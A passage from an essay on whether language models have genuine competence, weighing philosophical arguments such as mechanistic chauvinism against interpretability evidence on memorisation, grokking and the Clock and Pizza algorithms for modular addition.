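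The obvious reply is that a word can come to apply beyond the cases from which people learned it. "Computer" was once a job title for a person who did calculations, and "fly" now covers aeroplanes as well as birds. The argument about tickling is also much stronger for some words than for others. Knowing what a tickle is may require a sensation, but adding 36 and 59 does not, so a model's lack of a body is a poor reason to deny that it can add.

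The way researchers currently use the word "understand" doesn't settle whether competence requires human-like processing. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could in principle understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed.

Experiments can't refute a claim about what a word means, but they can provide evidence for or against the milder version. Zhang's decimal example supports it, because a person who explains a procedure flawlessly can usually carry it out, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 explained the procedure but failed to carry it out. Evidence that abilities that go together in people also go together in models with very different mechanisms would count against it, because calling what such a model did "reasoning" would not mislead people about what else it could do.

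### Foreseeing failures

We rely on people partly because we know roughly how they fail. An accountant who can value a company probably won't get a simple sum wrong, so an employer needn't test every sum. Mitchell and Krakauer connect the question of whether machines understand with how far we can trust them to drive cars or diagnose diseases, and they treat unpredictable errors as a sign that a machine lacks understanding. Their concern suggests why someone might want a machine to fail as we do, though they don't say that only human-like failures are predictable.

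In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how seeing a language model's answer to one question changes people's expectations of its performance on another. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers drew 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks and collected 18,972 judgements. Because most random pairs of questions led nobody to revise their estimate, they used a computer model to choose pairs that were more likely to prompt a revision.

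People's revisions followed a pattern. A version of BERT trained on the judgements predicted whether people would revise an estimate with an AUC of 0.81, meaning it would rank a pair of questions that changed people's minds above a pair that didn't 81% of the time. A baseline that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and guessing would score 0.50.

Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's predictions to estimate how well people's beliefs would match the actual answers of eight models. Let *y* be 1 if a model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be a person's confidence that it will. The score for one question is

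*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

so confidence earns credit when the model is right, and doubt earns credit when it is wrong. The number α sets the importance of avoiding mistakes. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers rescaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1. These are the results for four of the eight models:

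| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when mistakes mattered little. It scored worst when they mattered a great deal, because people who had seen it succeed became too confident about questions it would get wrong. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user might sensibly give the first model only arithmetic, but assume that the second can do all three. If the user gives the second model equal numbers of each kind of problem, it gets a third of them wrong, although it can do everything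 the first model can. Llama-2 (70B) made real mistakes of this sort. For example, it correctly tracked which football player was in which position, then failed on an almost identical problem.

The gaps at the 99% threshold are small, and that part of the study used beliefs predicted by BERT, not beliefs collected directly from people. Participants saw only one answer before revising their beliefs, whereas someone who works with a model every day sees thousands. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the study has no data on 2026 systems. It does show that a more capable model can be harder to judge from a single answer.

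A smaller experiment in the same paper directly compares forecasts about people and models. Participants saw answers to school chemistry questions and logic puzzles without knowing whether a person or a model had given them. Their expectations were more accurate when the answers came from people. This is the study's best support for the claim that we foresee human-like failures more easily, but the experiment covered only two tasks, and the human answers came from only 15 people.

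A model's processing doesn't have to be human-like for people to foresee its failures. Suppose that Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the last digit of 36 + 59 correctly but estimated the total poorly. It might answer 85, as would a child who forgot to carry the one. A teacher would recognise the mistake even though the mechanism behind it is unfamiliar. The failures don't have to look human either. A pocket calculator that runs out of digits fails in a way that no person does, but anyone who knows the size of its display can predict when it will happen. Vafa and colleagues suggest that better interfaces could show people where a model performs well, and they expect people's judgements to change as they learn more about these systems. Beckmann and Queloz instead connect trust with how parsimonious the mechanism is.

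The claim therefore depends on whether people can learn to predict unfamiliar failures. An experiment could give participants a month of practice with one model, or a description of its mechanism, and then compare how accurately they predict its mistakes and other people's. If they were equally accurate about both, a system would not need to fail the way people do for its failures to be predictable.

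## The view that a mechanism must be general but need not be human

Someone who has learned to add can do sums she was never shown. On the third view, competence at addition means having a method that works on new sums, however odd its steps. A stored table of sums therefore can't add, but a system with a general method can, even if no person has ever used that method.

### Mechanistic chauvinism

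Millière and Rathkopf defend this view by describing the mistake it avoids, which they call mechanistic chauvinism. When a model does at least as well as the average person, the mistake is to treat any substantive difference between its strategy and ours as evidence that its solution isn't general, and so to deny that it is competent. Their slogan for this attitude is "All cognitive kinds are human cognitive kinds."

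They call reasoning biased only if it lacks adequate justification, so distrusting a strategy for a good reason isn't chauvinism. A tester who distrusts estimating totals because she doubts it will work on long sums has a reason that concerns the method. She would be a chauvinist if she distrusted it merely because people don't estimate totals.

Millière and Rathkopf's main example is a model that learns a general algorithm for addition somewhat different from the one people use. They think the difference doesn't count against the model, because what matters is whether its strategy is robust and generalises. Such a model might even add better than people do. In an earlier preprint, they contrasted it with a model that relies on a giant lookup table of memorised sums. That model would not be competent, because it couldn't apply what it had stored to new cases. They concluded that competence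 should depend on the "generality and flexibility" of a system's computations. The published version keeps the addition example but leaves out the lookup table and the quoted phrase.

Millière and Rathkopf come closest to naming real chauvinists when they discuss linguistics. Many linguists in Chomsky's tradition would argue that language models lack genuine syntactic competence because they succeed through statistics on a massive scale, not through knowledge of hierarchical rules. Millière and Rathkopf reply that growing evidence suggests models do represent hierarchical syntax internally, although they may compute it differently from how formal theories propose. If competence means having one particular architecture that linguists have hypothesised in people, then models lack it by definition, whatever researchers discover about them.

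### Morgan's canon and anthropofabulation

Psychologists who study animals have argued about similar mistakes for more than a century. In 1894, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it, a rule now called Morgan's canon. The standard example of why the rule is needed is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to tiny movements of the people questioning him.

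If memorised sums and an algorithm would both explain a language model's answers, the canon favours memorised sums. Beckmann and Queloz grant that the most parsimonious account of language models is that they understand nothing, but argue that evidence from inside the models makes this account hard to maintain. The canon does not support mechanistic chauvinism, because it ranks explanations from lower to higher regardless of how human they are. An unfamiliar algorithm that works for every sum is no lower than column addition.

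The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" in a 2013 paper on Morgan's canon. Millière and Rathkopf explain it as a combination of two errors, defining psychological words by the human case and exaggerating how well people do. A dispute about rats shows how people can set a standard for animals that humans often fail. Alexandria Boyle's *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science* (2023) describes an experiment in which rats freed a trapped companion, sometimes to their own disadvantage. The experimenters took this as evidence of something like empathy. Sceptics wanted proof that the rats were responding only to the other rat's distress, and so would move away if that reduced it. But people often fail this test too. Someone may feel moved to hug a distressed friend even though being touched would distress the friend more, and we would still naturally call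 this empathy.

Anthropofabulation and mechanistic chauvinism can both lead a critic to deny that a model is competent, but for different reasons. A critic who faults a model for slips that people also make is guilty of anthropofabulation, an inflated picture of human performance. A critic who faults a model for adding without carrying digits may be right about how people perform, but is guilty of mechanistic chauvinism because they treat the human method as the only acceptable one.

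Buckner extended his concern to machines in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021). Millière and Rathkopf cite this paper when they warn against fighting one bias by entrenching another. They suspect that people judge models harshly to avoid anthropomorphism, which is a reasonable aim. They take their alternative from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who wrote of animal research that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

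### People as the yardstick

One objection is that humans are the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language, and language models learn from text that humans wrote. So it seems natural to measure the models against humans, especially when there is no agreed description of any other kind of competence.

Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to begin with a comparison to people. They use Boyle's term "investigative kinds" for the human abilities that serve as reference points. Researchers use an investigative kind to decide what to look for at the start, but what they find doesn't have to match it. For example, a researcher could begin by looking for a carrying step in how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. If she instead finds separate estimates of the total and the last digit, she can ask whether those steps do the job that carrying does for people, and then look for the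 same steps in other models.

Their second reply is that whether a model has a competence should be an empirical question. It stops being one if the definition requires a particular material, such as a biological brain. They therefore compare systems by what they compute and the steps they use, not by their hardware. They expect researchers to revise their list of competences as they learn about mechanisms, and to revise their search for mechanisms as the list changes. The result could be a set of categories designed to explain machines' strengths and weaknesses, with little resemblance to the human abilities researchers started from.

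This answers the objection as far as method is concerned, but it leaves open when a researcher should stop revising the term "addition." If she dropped every feature of human addition that the model lacked, she would eventually count anything as addition. The generality requirement is meant to prevent this, because a system that fails on new sums isn't adding under any useful revision of the term.

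### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz go further and say what internal structure a model needs. Their paper, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, starts from an old idea in philosophy that to understand something is to see how its parts are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each of which connects something different:

| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Structure required |
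|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing or property | A feature that unifies them and affects the output |
| State-of-the-world | Separate things, by facts about them | Links between features, which may have to change as the world does |
| Principled | Many facts, by a rule behind them | A compact circuit that carries out the rule |

A feature for eyes shows what Beckmann and Queloz mean by conceptual understanding. Researchers found that it responds to the word for "eye" in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley face, and to lines of code that draw an eye, although these inputs have almost nothing in common on the surface. Beckmann and Queloz also require that the model use the feature in producing its behaviour, a causal condition drawn from philosophical work on representation.

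State-of-the-world understanding needs links that go beyond what a concept means. A model can have features for Marie Curie and for physicists without connecting them. Beckmann and Queloz explain how an MLP layer can store such a link, using a simplified case in which each feature has its own neuron:

1. The layer's first set of weights combines the features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.
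2. A threshold blocks this feature if it is only weakly active, which filters out accidental signals.
3. If the feature passes, a large weight in the second set activates a feature for being in San Francisco, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream.

In real models, each feature is usually spread over many neurons, but the weights can connect patterns in the same way. These links are fixed once training ends, but some facts change while the model runs, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. A model that follows a game therefore also has to update its representation of the board.

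The third tier is closest to what Millière and Rathkopf require. Beckmann and Queloz lead up to it with a simple circuit called an induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" appears early in a text and "Michael" appears again later, the circuit helps predict "Jordan". An early attention head marks "Jordan" as the token that follows "Michael". When the second "Michael" appears, a later head finds the token with that mark and copies it. The procedure works equally well for random tokens, so it doesn't depend on knowing anything about Michael Jordan. But Beckmann and Queloz deny that it amounts to principled understanding, because it doesn't connect any facts. Their clear example of such understanding is a small network that learned a rule for modular addition, the kind used on a clock face.

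They also distinguish a principle that a model learned in training from one that it works out on the spot. The main test of working out new principles is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver sees a few examples of a pattern changing and has to infer the rule. Beckmann and Queloz report that language models typically find this harder than people do. Newer models do well on the original version of the test, though we can't tell from their scores alone how they find the rules. Beckmann and Queloz think that a procedure fixed in training can still embody understanding, just as a person can understand addition without inventing a new method for each sum.

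The tiers also show that requiring a general method makes sense only where there is a rule to learn. No algorithm could work out that Marie Curie was a physicist from her birth in Warsaw and her move to Paris, so anyone who knows her profession must have stored it. A lookup table is therefore a poor way to be competent at addition but a good way to be competent at recalling professions, provided that the model can find the fact however the question is worded.

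### A motley mix of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz argue that a language model can have several mechanisms for the same task, because training rewards anything that improves prediction and a large model has room for many mechanisms. Researchers therefore can't simply find the one mechanism for a task and judge how general it is. The mechanisms run in parallel and all contribute to the output. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, one pathway responds to words such as "plays" and "sport" by favouring sports in general, including football. Another responds to the name by favouring basketball and suppressing the alternatives, and both contribute to the answer "basketball".

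Those two pathways work well together, but Beckmann and Queloz stress that mechanisms vary greatly in quality, from text memorised word for word, through shortcuts and shallow heuristics, to the structures in the three tiers. They call this a "motley mix" and think it has no central control to consistently give the better mechanisms priority.

They withhold trust even from a model that has some real understanding, for two reasons. First, success on a test doesn't show which mechanisms produced it. The model may have used a principle, or many heuristics that happened to cover the test. Second, finding the principle inside the model doesn't settle how the model will behave, because simpler mechanisms may override it on the next input. On some syllogisms, for example, a model has a circuit for logical form but still judges the argument by how plausible its content sounds.

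Beckmann and Queloz anticipate the reply that people rely on shortcuts too. They think the difference is that people can notice a shortcut, override it, and look for a few principles that explain many things. They believe this striving for parsimony justifies trust in a person's understanding. The comparison is only as good as its picture of people, who don't always override their shortcuts, and it could easily become another case of anthropofabulation. But their two reasons for caution don't depend on it. Even if people's mechanisms were just as mixed, an employer would still want to know whether the accountant had produced the accounts by understanding the rules or by guessing.

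### Separating shared weights from memorising ones

Most evidence for the mix comes from individual circuits. In a more systematic study, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to separate the weights that a model uses for many inputs from those it uses to recite memorised text.

Their method relies on the loss, the penalty for bad predictions that training is designed to reduce. If a small change to some weights makes the loss rise steeply, the loss has high curvature in the direction of that change. Curvature is typically high for a single memorised passage, because a slight change can spoil an exact recitation. But different passages depend on different directions, so averaging over many texts almost removes each passage's sharp direction, while directions that many inputs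 share remain curved. Low average curvature therefore suggests that the weights have narrow uses.

A model has far too many weights for anyone to calculate every curvature exactly, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. At each weight matrix in the MLP layers, they recorded the incoming activity and the gradients, which indicate how changes in the matrix's output would affect the loss.
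2. They found the main directions in both records. Each pairing of a gradient direction *i* with an activity direction *j* defines one component of the weight matrix.
3. They estimated the curvature of each component as λ<sub>*i*</sub>μ<sub>*j*</sub>, where λ<sub>*i*</sub> and μ<sub>*j*</sub> measure how strong the two directions are in the records.
4. They ranked the components, kept the most curved ones until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the others.

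Researchers edited three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, a small open model from 2024. Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards, it could continue 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose the edit, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method, which needs examples of the text to be forgotten, reduced that rate only to 60%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

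The effects on other tasks varied widely:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics that relies on arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

One word problem shows how specific the damage to arithmetic was. The model had to find the total number of sheep in three cities. Before and after the edit, it wrote the same steps and correctly worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160. The original model then added these to get 260, while the edited one got 220.

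Merullo and colleagues also tested the method on an image classifier, where they could control what the model memorised. They gave 10% of the training pictures random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. After the edit, the classifier reproduced 3.5% of these false labels, down from 81.6%, and labelled 66.5% of the same pictures correctly, up from 10.5%. This is good evidence that the classifier already had a general ability to recognise the pictures, and that memorised answers had been overriding it.

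Beckmann and Queloz take the study as confirmation of the motley mix. It does show that a model uses some of its parts much more widely than others. It is less clear whether the narrowly used parts are also crude, because a mechanism may be called general if it works for every sum or if the model uses it for many kinds of text. Curvature measures something closer to the second. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 on one token in every thousand and zero on the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 on every token. Their averages are 0.1 and 1, so the edit would delete the first direction before the second. A perfect method for addition could also have a low average curvature because ordinary text contains few sums.

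The results for facts fit this reading. Performance on some rare kinds of fact, such as who runs a company, fell by 78%, while performance on common ones, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. It is implausible that the model had memorised the rare facts but worked out the common ones. Merullo and colleagues allow that low-curvature directions could contain precise and sophisticated structure. They say arithmetic may have suffered because the model had memorised the sums, or because exact calculation needs directions with narrow uses. Their study therefore can't establish that OLMo-2 lacks a general method for addition, and it includes no data on the much larger models of 2026.

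### How general is general enough

No method that anyone uses succeeds on every input. A person can't add million-digit numbers in her head, and a pocket calculator can't display them, but both can add. One way to allow for this is to separate the method from the resources available to carry it out. Column addition works for numbers of any length, and a person needs only more paper to continue. A stored table of two-digit sums has no steps to continue, so more paper wouldn't make it work for three-digit sums.

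But a user who needs only two-digit sums has no new cases on which the table could fail. If generality means success on new cases, whether the table counts as general depends only on whether someone widens the range of sums.

Beckmann and Queloz describe principled understanding as compression, in which one circuit replaces many memorised cases. Their description offers a better way to judge the table. Column addition requires a person to remember the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. That covers all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, or 81 pairs for each remembered sum. For twenty-digit numbers, it covers about 8 × 10<sup>37</sup> pairs per sum. The table covers one pair for each stored sum, whatever the range. Column addition also contains a small lookup table, so memorised items alone can't disqualify a method. The relevant measure is how many cases the method covers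 for each memorised item, which is a matter of degree.

Somebody still has to choose the inputs, and people who choose differently can reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence. Boyle gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators agreed that no human player would have made its 37th move in the second game, and many people called the move creative. Sceptics replied that AlphaGo couldn't play even minor variants of Go, and that creativity requires solving new problems through a general understanding of the world. Their opponents agreed with them about AlphaGo's abilities but could answer that someone may be creative in only one field.

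According to Boyle, such disputes often stall because the two sides have different scientific purposes, or haven't specified any. She proposes treating whether a non-human system has one of our capacities as a question about natural kinds, which she understands as the categories a field of science needs to explain and predict. In an earlier talk, *Don't Ask* (2020), she argued more bluntly that it makes sense to classify capacities only to serve some further theoretical interest.

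On this approach, the choice of inputs depends on a purpose but isn't arbitrary. Suppose a researcher puts column addition and the two-digit table in one category, "things that can add". She can't predict from this category how a system will do on three-digit sums. If she separates general methods from tables, she can predict that the methods will succeed and the tables will fail. The narrower category of general methods is therefore more useful to anyone who wants to explain or predict what happens outside the tested range. A shopkeeper whose prices never exceed two digits can reasonably ignore the distinction.

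Boyle also describes a test, from the philosopher David Chalmers, for disputes that may be only about words. The two sides stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree. If they stop saying "can add", they may find that one expects the model to fail on longer sums and the other doesn't. They can settle that by testing the model. If they agree about every sum and every internal step, the remaining disagreement is about the word, or about what they want the classification for.

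The test range also has to be fair. A sceptic who keeps adding harder cases will always find some that the model fails, and would find some that people fail too. Choosing the range in advance and giving people the same problems would guard against this.

### When a general mechanism doesn't control the output

Both pairs of philosophers accept that a non-human mechanism can be good enough for competence. They disagree about a model that has a general mechanism but doesn't always follow it. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic interference and count it among the auxiliary factors that can hide a competence. They consider the objection that the competence may simply be fragile, and answer that the general mechanism exists and that researchers can isolate its function, even if another process sometimes suppresses its output.

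Beckmann and Queloz also ask what produces the answer. They think a model of this kind deserves less trust than a mind with fewer, more unified mechanisms, though they don't deny that it has some understanding.

A transformer can have a general mechanism for a task and still answer wrongly, because its output depends on several mechanisms combined. Each mechanism can raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens, and the model usually outputs the token with the highest total. Suppose that a general circuit adds 4 points to the right answer, "95", while a memorised pattern adds 5 points to "96". If nothing else affects the scores, the model answers 96, although the general circuit did the sum correctly.

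An evaluator could therefore report two figures, one for how often the general circuit is right on its own and one for how often it determines the output. Imagine a model in which the circuit is right 99% of the time and determines 60% of the answers, while the other mechanisms are right half the time. Its overall accuracy is

0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.794

or about 79%. A model with one mediocre method could get the same score, but the two models would need different repairs. Removing the interference would bring the first up to 99% and do nothing for the second. This supports Millière and Rathkopf's claim that the first model has a competence that the second lacks. Someone who has to use the first model as it is, however, gets a wrong answer about one time in five, which supports Beckmann and Queloz's caution.

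The disagreement is narrower at the extreme, where the circuit never affects the output. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can sometimes decode a circuit that contributes little to what a network does, so finding one can't be enough to establish competence. Between the extremes, their verdict depends on whether a fair test may exclude the interference. Deleting the competing mechanisms arguably produces a different network, unlike calming an anxious student, who remains the same student. Researchers didn't have to delete anything from the small network that learned modular addition, because training eventually removed the memorised answers and left the general method to determine the output.

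## Modular addition by rotation

In modular addition, the count starts again at a fixed number called the modulus. A 12-hour clock has a modulus of 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 55 + 71 = 126 wraps round to 13. Most people would add the two numbers and subtract 113. Small neural networks can get the same answers by a method that schools don't teach, and there are so few possible sums that researchers can test them all. Modular addition is therefore a good case for testing whether a mechanism can be both plainly non-human and plainly general.

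### Late success on unseen sums

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on about 3,800 sums, 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers, and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the test sums, as it would if it had stored the training answers in a table. After around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Such a table can't explain the rise, because none of the test sums was in the training data. Even a table that ignored the order of the two numbers would cover only about 30% of the test sums.

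Researchers call this late jump grokking, after the word Robert Heinlein invented for deep understanding. Beckmann and Queloz write that someone discovered it when they forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday.

### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's algorithm from its weights and internal activity:

1. The network turns each number into an angle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle 2π*ka*/113, which is *ka* steps of 1/113 of a full turn. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, the coordinates of a point on a circle.
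2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points. If the numbers *a* and *b* have angles A and B, the standard formulas for adding angles give the coordinates of the sum:

   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

3. The network compares the result with every candidate answer *c*. The score at frequency *k* is cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.
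4. It adds up the scores for several frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

Frequency 1 is the easiest to follow. Each step is 360°/113, or about 3.2°, so 55 sits at 175.2° and 71 at 226.2°. Their coordinates are roughly (−0.997, 0.083) and (−0.692, −0.722). The first formula gives 0.690 + 0.060 = 0.75 and the second gives −0.057 + 0.720 = 0.66. The point (0.75, 0.66) lies at 41.4°, which is the position of 13. The two angles add up to 401.4°, which is the same position on the circle as 41.4°, so the network never has to represent 126 or subtract 113.

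At frequency 1, 14 sits only 3.2° further round the circle than the right answer, 13. It scores cos(3.2°) = 0.998, against 1 for 13, so a tiny disturbance could make the network output 14.

A higher frequency moves 13 and 14 apart. At frequency 14, they are 44.6° apart and the number 14 scores only 0.71. But 113 is prime, so changing the frequency only rearranges the same 113 points on the circle, and other numbers end up next to 13. At frequency 14, these are 5 and 21. Each differs from 13 by 8, and 8 × 14 = 112 is one short of a full turn. They score 0.998, as 14 did before.

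The network solves this problem by using five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer may sit close to the right one on some of the circles, but not on all of them. If each frequency has equal weight, the scores for 55 + 71 are:

| Candidate | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 14 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
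| 21 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 29 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 29 and its mirror image 110, both 16 steps from 13. The right answer now leads by 2.41 with five frequencies, compared with 0.002 with one. The real network weights its frequencies somewhat unequally, but the principle is the same. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points, and each used the same algorithm with its own set of three or four frequencies.

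### Evidence for the mechanism

A formula can fit a network's answers without being what the network computes, so Nanda and colleagues also interfered with the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output scores made its predictions clearly worse. Removing nearly everything except the five improved its predictions, reducing the penalty for errors by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions in the MLP's activity that carry the cosines and sines, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. These results make it unlikely that the network has a second mechanism that could produce the answers by itself.

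The finished network also passes the generality test of how many cases a method covers per memorised item. It does contain a lookup table of the 113 numbers' positions on the circles, but those 113 entries cover 12,769 pairs. That is 113 pairs per entry, compared with 81 per memorised item for column addition of two-digit numbers.

It is slightly less clear whether the method is non-human, since anyone who reads a clock uses rotation to add hours. But people don't multiply cosines and sines at five frequencies to add 55 and 71. Someone who thinks competence requires human-like processing would have to say that this network can't do modular addition, even though it gets almost every possible sum right by a method that a mathematician can follow and check.

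### Why the general circuit didn't show at first

Nanda and colleagues used what they had learned about the finished network to examine earlier stages of its training. At each stage they measured how well it did with only the five key frequencies, and how well it did on the training sums without them. They found three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The network learned the training sums without using the key frequencies. |
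| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | It relied more and more on the key frequencies for the training sums, but still did badly on the test sums. |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers disappeared, and test accuracy jumped. |

The rotation circuit grew gradually over thousands of epochs before test accuracy suddenly jumped. Accuracy barely moved during those epochs because the memorised answers were still affecting the output.

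On a training sum, the memorised part and the rotation circuit both raise the right answer's score. On a new sum, the memorised part only adds noise to the scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rotation circuit has reached a fifth of its final strength. For 55 + 71 it gives 1 point to 13 and about 0.52 to 29. If the noise adds 0.6 to 29, the network answers 29. At full strength, the circuit would put 13 ahead by 2.41 points, and the same noise would not change the answer. Test accuracy can therefore improve both because the circuit grows and because the noise shrinks. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies, the partly trained network did better on new sums, which confirms that the other components were reducing its accuracy.

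Weight decay, a part of the training procedure that keeps shrinking the network's weights, removed the memorised answers. Memorisation and the rotation circuit can both get the training sums right, but the rotation circuit can do it with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. The networks didn't grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. With enough training data, performance on training and test sums improved together, with no delay.

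Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this explanation correctly predicted two further effects. One is ungrokking, in which a network that has learned to generalise returns to memorising when training continues on too few examples. The other is semi-grokking, in which the late improvement stops well short of perfect accuracy. So a network won't necessarily come to rely on a general mechanism, or keep relying on one.

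Partway through circuit formation, the network contains a general mechanism that doesn't yet control the output. A tester who looked only at its answers would conclude that it had memorised its sums and learned nothing else. That conclusion would accurately describe what the network could do at the time, but it would underestimate what the network could do with the noise removed.

### The Clock and the Pizza

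Training doesn't always produce the same algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks with a modulus of 59. They called Nanda's algorithm the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza, which also starts by placing numbers on circles. The Pizza then finds the point halfway between the two numbers' positions, whereas the Clock adds their angles.

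A clock face shows why this works. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies between the centre and 7, and the midpoint of 12 and 2 lies between the centre and 1, so both are on the straight line through 1 and 7. Both pairs add up to 2 on a clock, and every other pair with that sum also has its midpoint on this line. Pairs with a different sum have their midpoints on a different line. The region around each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza, so the network can find the answer by working out which slices contain the midpoint.

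With *w* = 2π*k*/59, the midpoint has the coordinates

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The first factor gives the distance from the centre, and its sign gives the side of the centre. The rest gives the direction of the line, which depends only on the sum. The MLP layer then removes the sign and doubles the angle, using the fact that |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. The final score for a candidate *c* is

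|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The Clock's score is the second factor alone. The Pizza's extra factor is a weakness because it shrinks when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 10 + 4 gives 2 and 9 + 3 gives 12, but the midpoint of both pairs is the centre, so the Pizza can't distinguish them. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but on the circle for frequency 1, the right answer's score falls from 1 to about 0.03 when the two numbers are 29 apart.

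Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they had fixed, so that it treated every input alike. The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which ordinary attention can do. The Pizza needs only averages and absolute values, which suit an MLP. They used several tests to tell the two apart:

| Test | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
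| How similarly the two inputs affect the scores (Pizza predicts near 100%) | 99% | 33% |
| How little the right answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs (0 to 1, low for Pizza) | 0.17 | 0.85 |

When the fixed-attention network was cut down to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

The fixed-attention network got only 32.8% of sums right with one circle, but 91.4% with three. It had also learned three companion circles, where numbers that are nearly opposite on the first three sit close together. With all six it got every sum right, though Zhong and colleagues found that the companions play little part in the final predictions. The network was in effect running several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once, and their combined output compensated for the errors of each.

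Other networks were harder to classify. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, they found signs that some networks use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Only 34% of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. The rest were just as accurate but used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

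### Whether equal accuracy means equal competence

If competence is the capacity to meet a standard under suitable conditions, a Clock network and a Pizza network that both get every sum right have the same competence at modular addition. But damage would make them fail differently. A Pizza network reduced to one circle gets no sums right when the inputs are certain distances apart, while the accuracy of a Clock network reduced the same way doesn't depend on the distance. For an engineer who plans to compress the networks or run them on unreliable hardware, suitable conditions include some damage, so the networks may differ in competence.

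Later work also questions whether the methods are different. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had studied. In both, the inputs to the first layer of MLP neurons formed a filled disc, as the Pizza predicts, rather than the bare circle the Clock predicts. They found the same similarity across hundreds of newly trained networks, and concluded that the Clock in its original form is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. If they are right, the standard account is wrong about part of the middle steps, but its description of the circles, frequencies and final scoring still holds.

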